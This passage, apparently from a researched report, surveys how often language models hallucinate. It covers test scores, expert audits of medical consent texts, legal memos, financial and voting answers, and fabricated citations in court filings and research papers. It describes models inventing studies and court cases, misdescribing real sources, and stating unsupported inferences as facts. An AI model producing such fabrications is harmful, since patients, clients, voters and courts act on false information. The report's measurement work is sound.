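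Search also changed the kind of error that remained. In the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a missing or misdescribed source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, at least three quarters of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims and nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's cited a genuine source that didn't support them. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because papers' titles appear all over the web while their details appear only in the full text, and the models often couldn't open the PDF files that contain it. Confirming that the cited paper exists would catch few of these errors.

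Hallucination rates rose from round to round in law, medicine and research. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation that a model processes for each new answer. In the research conversations, they counted repeats for seven models, which repeated between 4% and 20% of their incorrect first-round references in later rounds.

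The follow-up questions may also explain part of the rise. In law, the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, so later rounds may have asked about rarer facts. In coding, errors became less common over the conversation, and Fan and colleagues credit the questions, which narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, when a lawyer keeps pressing a model for more detail on the same point, the later answers will probably need more checking than the first.

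More reasoning helped only sometimes. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although it was higher at the medium setting than at the low one. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% throughout. Models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and research papers than on real but obscure ones. But *PhantomBench* found that models treated invented concepts much like rare real ones, so the difference may depend on the type of question. If Fan's pattern holds in law, asking about a real decision by a minor tribunal is riskier than asking about one that doesn't exist, because the model was trained on just enough text about the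 real decision to attempt an answer.

### From test scores to everyday error rates

None of these percentages estimates how often a model is wrong in ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues chose questions partly because they were difficult for models, and Artificial Analysis removed the easiest remaining questions for version 1.1. A 57% hallucination rate on this harder set is a poor guide to how often a model would make errors when explaining a well-known statute.

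Easier questions give much lower figures. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% of claims for OpenAI's GPT-5 family without web access. On their own questions, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%. The gap reflects the combined effect of differences in the subjects, the demand for citations and the method of checking.

Language models make some errors even on very easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of simple arithmetic, reading and logic in which a model has to answer the same question correctly every time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so for just over 92% of the question families. An error rate of only 0.8% per answer could produce that result if the model answered ten times per family and its errors were independent.

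The reference answers can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished physics calculations. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If 3% of AA-Omniscience's reference answers were wrong, those errors could account for up to 1.5 of the 2 percentage points of wrong answers that Argon gives, but for less than 3 of Fable 5.2's 12. The lowest error rates on the board are therefore the least certain relative to their size.

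Graders also make errors and odd decisions. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions at launch, the grader had to mark "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer was software version 1.5.0, but accept 1.75 metres for a person whose height is 1.73. In a check of about 120 claims from the research questions in *HalluHard*, the judging model agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judging model also rejected a legal citation if any part of it was wrong, including the year or the page, so a practising lawyer would consider some of the "hallucinated" legal claims minor slips.

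A new edition of a test can change a score considerably. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original AA-Omniscience questions in September 2026 and 4% on version 1.1 a month later. The new questions, the grader or an update to the model could each have contributed. Memorised questions don't seem to be distorting the current scores, since results on version 1.1's public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

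Short answers also differ from documents. An AA-Omniscience question asks for one fact and explicitly invites the model to decline. In a memo, the model chooses which facts to include. It can leave out a date it is unsure of, which should reduce errors, but it may also guess to keep the paragraph complete. Fan and colleagues found substantially more abstention on their short questions than in long answers, so Argon may abstain less often in a ten-page draft than it does on AA-Omniscience.

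The scores also weight all errors equally. Naming the wrong county for a farm lowers a model's score as much as giving the wrong dose of a drug. Some newer tests grade whole documents and take the seriousness of errors into account. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on 120 legal tasks, gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

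## Expert audits of answers in law, medicine, finance and public information

In an expert audit, reviewers read a whole answer or document of the kind a patient, client or voter might receive, and judge whether that person could rely on it. They can therefore count omissions as well as false statements, whereas a short-answer test compares one fact with an answer key. Many published failure rates include both, so a headline figure can be several times the share of answers that contain something untrue.

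### Medical documents

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, distinguished the two kinds of error. They compared two consent texts for each of 70 patients who had received targeted drugs for rheumatic and immune diseases at Beijing Tongren Hospital in 2025. The patient's physician wrote one, and the model DeepSeek-V4-pro generated the other. A consent text sets out the patient's condition, the risks and benefits of the treatment, and the alternatives. The model's text drew on the patient's records up to the day before the signing and followed the same outline as the physician's. Two other physicians checked every clinical statement against the records, and a third settled their disagreements.

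The table gives the number of texts with at least one error of each type.

| | DeepSeek-V4-pro | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 |
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) |

Xie and colleagues use *hallucination* narrowly, mostly for a plausible inference that the text presents as a fact about the patient. For instance, if a record shows long-term steroid use, a text might state that the patient has weakened bones, although nobody has measured them. The researchers classify misstatements of the record as inaccuracies. Both are hallucinated claims under the broader definition, so between 27% and 37% of the model's texts contained at least one, compared with 7% of the physicians' texts. The exact figure for the model depends on how many texts contained both kinds of error. The physicians omitted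 information more often, but that difference could be due to chance (adjusted *p* = 0.23).

Three rheumatologists also scored all 140 texts without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the model's texts a median of 60 points and the physicians' texts 50, largely because the model covered risks, benefits and alternatives more fully. Both sets had a median of 4 for fidelity to the records, and the small difference between them was not statistically significant after correction. Although the rheumatologists had the complete case data, they scored each document as a whole and barely noticed a difference that was obvious once other physicians traced the statements one by one.

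The study covers one model, one hospital and one kind of document, and no patient saw the model's texts. The task was also easier than much medical writing, because all the information needed was in a single set of records.

Errors were more varied when models had to find the evidence themselves. In August 2025, Knauer, Greß and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high to update a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers (*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, 2026). Both models could search the web. Cancer specialists checked the drafts against the original studies and found 36 errors in Gemini's and 62 in o4-mini-high's. The errors in o4-mini-high's draft included 12 studies that didn't exist and 15 cases of wrong data, a category that includes attaching one real trial's results to another. Both drafts tended to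 overstate the evidence, for example by describing modest effects as practice-changing.

The specialists also checked every trial result in the drafts, such as a median survival time, and accepted it only if both the number and its clinical context matched the source. Gemini got 20 of 23 right, and o4-mini-high got 16 of 26. In the first half of its draft, o4-mini-high got 11 of 13 right, but in the second half it got only 5 of 13. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 25, so the decline is plausible but far from certain. If it is real, a reviewer who checks the opening pages carefully and then speeds up will think the rest is more accurate than it is.

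In a separate test, Knauer and colleagues gave models the names of 80 cancer studies, one at a time, and asked for ten details of each. The best model scored 99.2%, which suggests that the models could usually find a study's results and that the trouble came partly from combining many studies in one long document. The choice of studies probably also explains part of the difference. A senior oncologist had picked the 80 as landmarks in their fields, and details of landmark trials appear in many places, while the guideline also required less famous evidence.

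### Legal research and legal drafting

By 2024, legal publishers had begun to sell research assistants that search a database of cases and statutes and pass the results to a language model. Some advertised their citations as "hallucination-free". In the best-known audit of legal tools, conducted that year, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

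LawNext (2024) reported that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%, partly because it wrote longer answers. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* calls both tools a substantial improvement over GPT-4 used without a legal database.

These percentages are a poor guide to the products on sale now. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study very nice but outdated, and criticises people who still cite it against vendors. Magesh and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested newer models. The audit is still useful for its definition of an error, under which citing a real case that doesn't support the point is as much a failure as citing an invented one.

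Newer measurements grade finished legal work. In May 2026, the legal AI company Harvey released a benchmark modelled on how large law firms assign and review work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). A language model receives an instruction and a client's files, and must produce a document for review. LawNext (2026) describes one task about a fictional $458 million acquisition. The model must read eight material contracts and other papers, find the clauses that take effect when a company changes hands, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo passes only if it meets all 57 grading criteria, which cover nine legal issues hidden in the files.

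In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on November 19, the leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27% of the 120 private tasks, although it met 96% of the individual criteria. If each criterion had an independent 96.3% chance of success, a task with 57 criteria would pass only 12% of the time. The actual pass rate is higher, which suggests that failures cluster in some tasks or that many tasks have fewer criteria.

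Argon's 73% failure rate includes memos that overlook a clause as well as memos that invent one, so it isn't a hallucination rate. All-or-nothing grading is also sensitive to grading mistakes, and Harvey uses two language models, rather than lawyers, as judges. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied criteria would fail 44% of flawless memos with 57 criteria. The earlier version also had 17 criteria that no model could have satisfied, which Harvey removed. They may have made as many as 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

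A model's closed-book knowledge is a poor guide to how well it does these tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the closed-book test AA-Omniscience but passes 5% of the tasks here, ranking 37th of 44 models. The models are given the documents and have no internet access, so careful reading and complete coverage matter more than knowing many facts.

### Financial questions

In September 2026, the UK company Saturn reported that AI models make mistakes on 57% of questions about personal finance. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that consumers shouldn't rely on general chatbots. According to Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), its own team put 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each question five times, producing more than 10,000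 answers. The 57% figure excludes one model that its developer had since retired.

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that 18.4% of the failed answers left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in other ways. Another 6.1% contained invented rules, and 2.3% contained outdated guidance. Randall doesn't say what was wrong with the remaining 36%, but they presumably include wrong calculations.

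If each failed answer belongs to one category, about 32% of all answers were incomplete, 3.5% contained an invented rule and 1.3% were out of date. Another 21% failed for unexplained reasons. False statements could therefore account for failures in about 5% to 25% of all answers, well below the 57% in the headlines. Some of the incomplete answers may also have contained false claims, since the breakdown appears to record only one type of failure per answer.

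The models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Strict grading probably explains much of this figure, since current models seem unlikely to be wrong about basic finance that often. On questions that combined several tax rules with precise figures, they failed 88% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

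Even a 3.5% rate of invented rules matters when people act on the answers. Citing the *Financial Times*, *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes an invented rule that borrowers can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. In another answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 misexplained a pension tax rule in a way that could have cost the user £17,500. An omission can cost as much. A correct explanation of a pension allowance may be worthless if it leaves out the deadline for using it and the user finds out too late.

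### Voting questions in English and Spanish

Incomplete answers also outnumbered false ones when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online disinformation, audited chatbots' answers about US elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers in June 2026 from the default free versions of six models with web search switched on: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

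Three quarters of the answers were to ordinary questions about voting in ten states, such as which documents a voter needs. The researchers first wrote reference answers from official sources, then asked each question once in English and once in Spanish. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand. They marked an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, lose a ballot or be turned away.

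| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% | 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

All six models did worse in Spanish than in English, but the size of the drop varied widely. The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 89% to 82% for GPT-5.5, from 64% to 40% for DeepSeek, and from 61% to 38% for Muse Spark. About 64% of the gap between the languages came from incomplete answers, even though the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. Literal translation caused some of the problems by blurring the difference between terms such as "polling place" and "county election office".

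In press interviews summarised by ISD, de la Fuente suggested that models are less precise in Spanish because they have fewer sources to draw on. Models cited similar types of source in both languages, so the gap doesn't seem to come from relying on worse websites. Answers without any citation did especially badly, with only a third complete overall and fewer than one in ten complete in Spanish. This suggests that some of the gap comes from answers written without a search, though models may also skip the search more often on some kinds of question.

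The remaining 600 answers were to loaded questions that contained false or misleading claims, for instance about voting by noncitizens. The language gap almost disappeared on these questions, with the models rejecting the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed the claims in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. A model that rejects well-known false claims can still give voters wrong practical information, such as an incorrect postal deadline. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute these results to the extensive press coverage and fact-checking of well-known election claims, and warn that models may do worse on new or local rumours.

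On four of the 150 ordinary questions, seven to nine of the 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate, and models from different companies often made the same mistake. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters' deadline for fixing a mismatched signature as five business days after the election, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days. In at least one language, all six gave an outdated answer about undated ballot envelopes in Pennsylvania, where a 2025 court ruling had changed the rule. Someone who checked one chatbot's answer to these questions against another's could easily have got the same wrong answer from both.

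De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes and disputes, so the error rates are probably higher than the national average. They collected five of the six models' answers through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. Some of the results may already be out of date. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by October 20, 2026, ChatGPT was drawing on voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials.

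Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that, in a study by the company Forum AI, 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure includes answers that were factually correct but that the graders considered slanted or poorly sourced. Nearly 36% of the answers contained at least one factual error. This is three times the share of outdated or inaccurate English answers in ISD's audit, but Forum AI asked about the news as well as voting procedures.

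### The same question on different days

Most of these audits asked each question only once or a few times. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for changes over time in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

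Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases a model's answer changed materially when the question was repeated, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on one day in ten. An audit that asks once has a 90% chance of recording the model as reliable, yet over ten weeks users would get the wrong answer on about seven days. A single correct reply is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer that question correctly next time, though averages over many questions are less affected by this problem.

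Answers can also change with the context of the question. One example in ISD's audit is Utah's rule about writing four identifying digits on a postal ballot. A ballot without the digits can still count in 2026, because officials can check the signature instead. When the researchers asked about the rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this alternative. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative. The models evidently had access to the information but often left it out when the rule was a side issue, as it might be in one paragraph of a longer memo.

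New information on the web can change answers too. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about dubious claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and again afterwards. It found 39 major errors in five months, such as accepting an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Several models corrected their errors after publication, often citing the new article. Grok's second answer dropped a made-up quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but falsely stated that he wasn't the mayor.

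The trial doesn't yield an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many answers the 39 errors came from. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website handled the same claims correctly. OpenAI pointed out that the test used links to social media posts instead of the original images and videos. These are fair reasons not to treat the result as a measure of everyday use, but they explain less well why a model would give a correct answer and then a wrong one through the same interface.

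### False answers and incomplete ones

The table puts the results that allow a separation side by side. The finance figures are the estimates derived from Randall's breakdown.

| | False, outdated or unsupported | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Consent texts by DeepSeek-V4-pro | 27–37% | 9% |
| Consent texts by physicians | 7% | 20% |
| Financial answers | 5–25% | 32% |
| Voting answers in English | 12% | 16% |
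| Voting answers in Spanish | 18% | 27% |

The rows can't be used to rank fields by risk, because a consent text makes many more claims than an answer about a postal deadline. DeepSeek also followed an outline of what to cover, while a chatbot answering a short question had to identify the relevant exceptions and deadlines without one. This may be why DeepSeek's consent texts had few omissions. A detailed template can prevent omissions, but it may also lead a model to fill in a section for which the records contain nothing.

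### How supplied sources change the errors

Documents and search results reduce errors most when one source contains the whole answer. Knauer and colleagues' best model was almost perfect when reporting on one famous trial. False claims remained common when a model had to combine sources or go beyond them to satisfy a request. The consent texts are the clearest example, because the model had the patient's records and still added unsupported facts to more than a quarter of the texts.

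When models are given sources, they also tend to misdescribe them rather than invent facts. In Fan and colleagues' tests, most of the errors that remained with web search cited a real source that didn't support the claim. A 2025 audit by European broadcasters found similar problems in news answers. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reported that 22 public media organisations, including the BBC, gave chatbots access to their journalism and found errors in about 45% of the answers. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 72% of Gemini's answers misattributed information or gave no source, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Perplexity stated that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

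A model with a search tool can still cite references that didn't come from a search. Even with web access, o4-mini-high invented 12 cancer studies and took wrong data from real ones 15 times. It was error-prone even by the standards of 2025, so current models may well invent fewer.

### Which details fail

The theory about rare facts predicts errors in details that few documents mention. The audits also found models stating rules that used to be correct. Arizona's old deadline for fixing a signature probably appears on many more web pages than the temporary one that replaced it. If so, its repetition in the training data makes a model more likely to give the old deadline, and a web search may turn up the old page as well. In ISD's audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 2024 election dates 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 answers.

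Models also tend to leave out the conditions on a rule. An answer about voting in Ohio might name a polling place without explaining that the right one depends on when and where the voter moved. The British consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot wrongly stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. Full Fact saw models present rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. The lymphoma drafts listed drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment, although the guideline was for German-speaking countries.

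These errors are hard to spot because each wrong answer would be correct for a different year, place or person. Prompting can make the problem worse. Researchers at the Open Data Institute tested models on questions about UK government services and found that giving them sample answers to imitate made their replies shorter and less accurate, and led them to focus on information that the government's website didn't support.

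### How people did on the same tasks

Few audits compare models' work with people's. In the Beijing audit, the physicians' consent texts contained no unsupported inferences, but 7% misstated the records and 20% left out something important. Those texts came from routine work, so they reasonably represent what a patient there would otherwise have signed.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), an older German study, set a higher human standard by comparing ChatGPT 3.5 with the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School. It used 70 consecutive questions that doctors and medical students had sent to the centre in 2023, almost all about a particular patient. Three doctors with between 1 and 23 years of experience graded the replies without knowing their origin, and all three found false information more often in the chatbot's. The centre's replies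 had already passed through a team and a senior physician, which few everyday documents do. ChatGPT 3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Expert publications also contain mistakes. Knauer and colleagues used Gemini and o4-mini-high to look for errors in 28 cancer guidelines that medical societies had updated in 2025, then checked the models' findings by hand. The median guideline had 16.5 confirmed formal errors, such as typing mistakes and inconsistencies. A few guidelines had more serious faults, including invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of disease stages. These counts can't be fairly compared with the errors in the models' lymphoma drafts, because the reviewers looked for different things.

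The voting and personal finance results are harder to interpret because there are no human answers to compare them with. De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials about the questions but didn't have election staff answer them, and Randall gives no score for human financial advisers. Many competent advisers answering from memory would probably fail Saturn's all-or-nothing standard, though an adviser can ask about the client's circumstances before replying.

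Some evidence suggests that models now do better than people on certain legal tasks. The legal software vendor Vaquill reports that in an October 2025 test by Vals AI, several legal tools and ordinary ChatGPT scored above a group of practising lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies whose tools Magesh and colleagues had tested, declined to take part.

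## False claims found in court filings, research papers and official reports

In the audits above, researchers requested answers and graded them. False claims in court filings, published papers and official reports remained after a lawyer signed the filing, referees accepted the paper, or a client paid for the report. These claims are direct evidence of what people let through, but researchers can study only the ones that somebody eventually noticed.

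### Counting the court cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by November 23, 2026. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best for the United States because its court records are easier to obtain. In the United Kingdom, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

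Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case only when a court or tribunal has found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. It therefore misses invented citations that nobody notices or that the judge doesn't mention. The 2,334 cases also don't yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people now write with AI or how many citations those filings contain. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

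The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 cases so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, but cases added later may shrink it. Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 from the database's total leaves 944 from earlier years, so about 1,406 cases date from before April 2026. The database listed only 1,455 cases on May 17, which would leave 49 for the first seven weeks of a quarter that eventually had 435. If the quarters go by date of decision, many cases must have entered the database weeks or months late, and the most recent quarters will probably grow. Decisions also come well after the filings they concern, so a count for autumn 2026 partly reflects models people used in 2025.

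Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Many of those filings probably had no professional review, so the total is weak evidence about how well lawyers check their filings. Individual cases in which lawyers signed the filing are more informative.

### A real case with a false description

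Invented citations were the most common error in court incidents up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). Misdescribed precedents and false quotations were also frequent. The best-known incident, *Mata v. Avianca*, involved at least six decisions that didn't exist. Charlotin records that when opposing counsel and the court challenged the decisions, the lawyers supplied what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

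A search for the case name exposes an error like that within minutes. Such a search would have helped much less in a recent dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate cases. Judge Lori Will described the events in an order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026). On January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, opposing counsel reported fictitious citations, invented quotations and legal principles that the cited decisions didn't contain. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

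One of these descriptions concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries, people who manage something on others' behalf, almost always have a personal financial stake in the organisations they serve. Will found nothing like this in the decision, which is about using company funds for personal benefit. A reviewer who checked only whether *Perconti* existed would have found it in any legal database. In a letter the day after his correction, the lawyer insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but *Perconti* did not support the principle he cited it for.

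Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had a junior attorney and a paralegal check the citations in a brief, then filed it without personally verifying the authorities. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of those safeguards.

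A citation check can mean anything from confirming a page number to reading the whole decision, so the details of a check matter more than the fact that it took place. Will ordered the lawyer to explain what instructions the paralegal had received, which tools the firm had used and whether any attorney had compared the cited text with the source.

Lawyers' explanations after the event should be treated with some caution. This lawyer's first letter blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check, though he later accepted full responsibility. Brinsa also describes a federal government lawyer who told a court that his filing contained false quotations because he had filed a draft by mistake. He didn't disclose that the quotations came from an AI platform, and the Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

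Misdescribed cases probably make up a larger share of the errors in filings than of the errors recorded in court decisions. Suppose a set of filings contains 100 invented cases and 400 real ones with false descriptions. If opponents and judges catch half of the inventions but only 5% of the false descriptions, court decisions will record 50 inventions and 20 false descriptions. Inventions would then be 71% of the recorded errors but only 20% of the actual ones. These catch rates are hypothetical, but court decisions very likely understate the share of false descriptions, because those take longer to find. Misdescribed sources were also the main remaining error in Fan and colleagues' tests with web search.

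### Several readers and no check

Additional reviewers catch an invented citation only if one of them looks it up. Techdirt describes a custody dispute over a dog named Kyra, in which an invented citation passed from a Reddit post to one party's declaration and then to that party's lawyer's letter. The opposing lawyer copied it into a draft order, the judge signed the order, and the citation reappeared in filings on appeal. Neither the lawyers nor the judge had looked up the case. The appeal court published its opinion to stress that judges as well as lawyers must check that cited authorities are real.

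In a federal case in Delaware, the court itself discovered AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers were responsible for the brief. One was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the district who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three had violated rules of professional conduct and issued $3,000 sanctions against the other two. The court evidently gave some weight to the late delivery, but didn't excuse local counsel from the duty to check the brief.

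Opposing lawyers have the best reason to look for errors, since finding one damages the other side, but they sometimes miss them. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers over the past year for failing to identify and report fake citations in their opponents' filings. Getting caught also doesn't guarantee that lawyers will check better the second time. Masnick (2026) reports that after a court caught lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, citing fake cases, their corrected brief contained more of them.

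### Invented references at an AI conference

In January 2026, a month after the NeurIPS 2025 conference, GPTZero reported 100 invented citations in papers accepted there. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-generated text and false references, and NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found the citations in 53 of them, or 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers usually concentrate on a paper's methods and results.

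GPTZero's software looks for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and flags it if nothing matches or if only some of the details do. A member of the company's machine-learning team then checked every flag by hand (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Partial matches require judgement, because people also misspell names and cite the wrong year. Alex Cui, the company's technology chief, gave the example of a real paper with five non-existent authors added, a mistake he thought no human would reasonably make.

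Ansari sorted the 100 citations by their most prominent fault.

| Main fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| Authors, title and publication details all invented | 66 |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 |
| Working identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Template text left unfilled | 2 |
| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 |

Each citation also received a label for a secondary fault. In 29 cases, this was a working identifier that belonged to another paper. Including the four in the table, about a third of the citations linked to a real but different paper. A reviewer who clicked on one might not have compared the titles. The mixed citations were also deceptive. One named nine power-system researchers who had published together in 2020, but gave the wrong title, volume and page numbers.

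Ansari reports as a critical finding that every citation combined several faults, and argues that this is why reviewers missed them. But the coding procedure called for two labels per citation, which guaranteed the 100% figure, and one person did all the coding. The two unfilled templates suggest a simpler explanation. One lists the authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a link "to be updated". Reviewers could spot that without a database, so the reviewers of that paper probably never read its reference list closely.

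The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Asking reviewers to flag what they notice is much weaker than asking them to look up every reference, and the conference had 21,575 submissions to review. The board also argued that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper. An author may have known the source and asked a model only to format the entry. That argument is more convincing for the 27 mixed citations than for the 66 that match no real source.

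The results don't show what share of false citations reviewers miss, because GPTZero examined only accepted papers. Reviewers had missed or ignored every false citation it found, but they may have caught others in papers that the conference rejected. GPTZero also benefits commercially from such findings. Goldman reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, has hired it to check submissions. However, its NeurIPS list is public, so anyone can check the examples.

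### Two audits of the research literature

Academic researchers have since searched far larger collections. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US archive of full-text articles. The papers appeared between January 2023 and February 18, 2026.

Their software used the PubMed identifier attached to each reference to retrieve a record, then compared that record with the reference. When the two didn't match, filters removed mismatches caused by formatting, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out references that were merely inaccurate. For example, one paper cited *Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID*, probably a careless reference to a real article with a longer title about depression and anxiety in young people with intellectual disabilities. The software then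 searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. It counted a title as invented if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the detection software had classified them. Its estimated precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it classified as invented may not be. The check didn't measure how many invented references the software missed.

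The audit may have missed many invented references. It excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, most of which pointed to websites, books and other unindexed material. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier either, so the audit included an invented reference only if it carried a real paper's identifier.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives by title rather than by identifier, allowing for differences in spelling and format. They used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles. Some still had no match, including the titles of some real works that the databases didn't cover.

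Zhao and colleagues separated inventions from these ordinary failures by using the years before language models became popular as a baseline. If 1% of titles had no match before ChatGPT and 1.3% had none later, they would attribute the extra 0.3 percentage points to hallucination. The method estimates a total without deciding whether any particular reference is invented. Typing errors don't inflate the estimate unless they have become more common.

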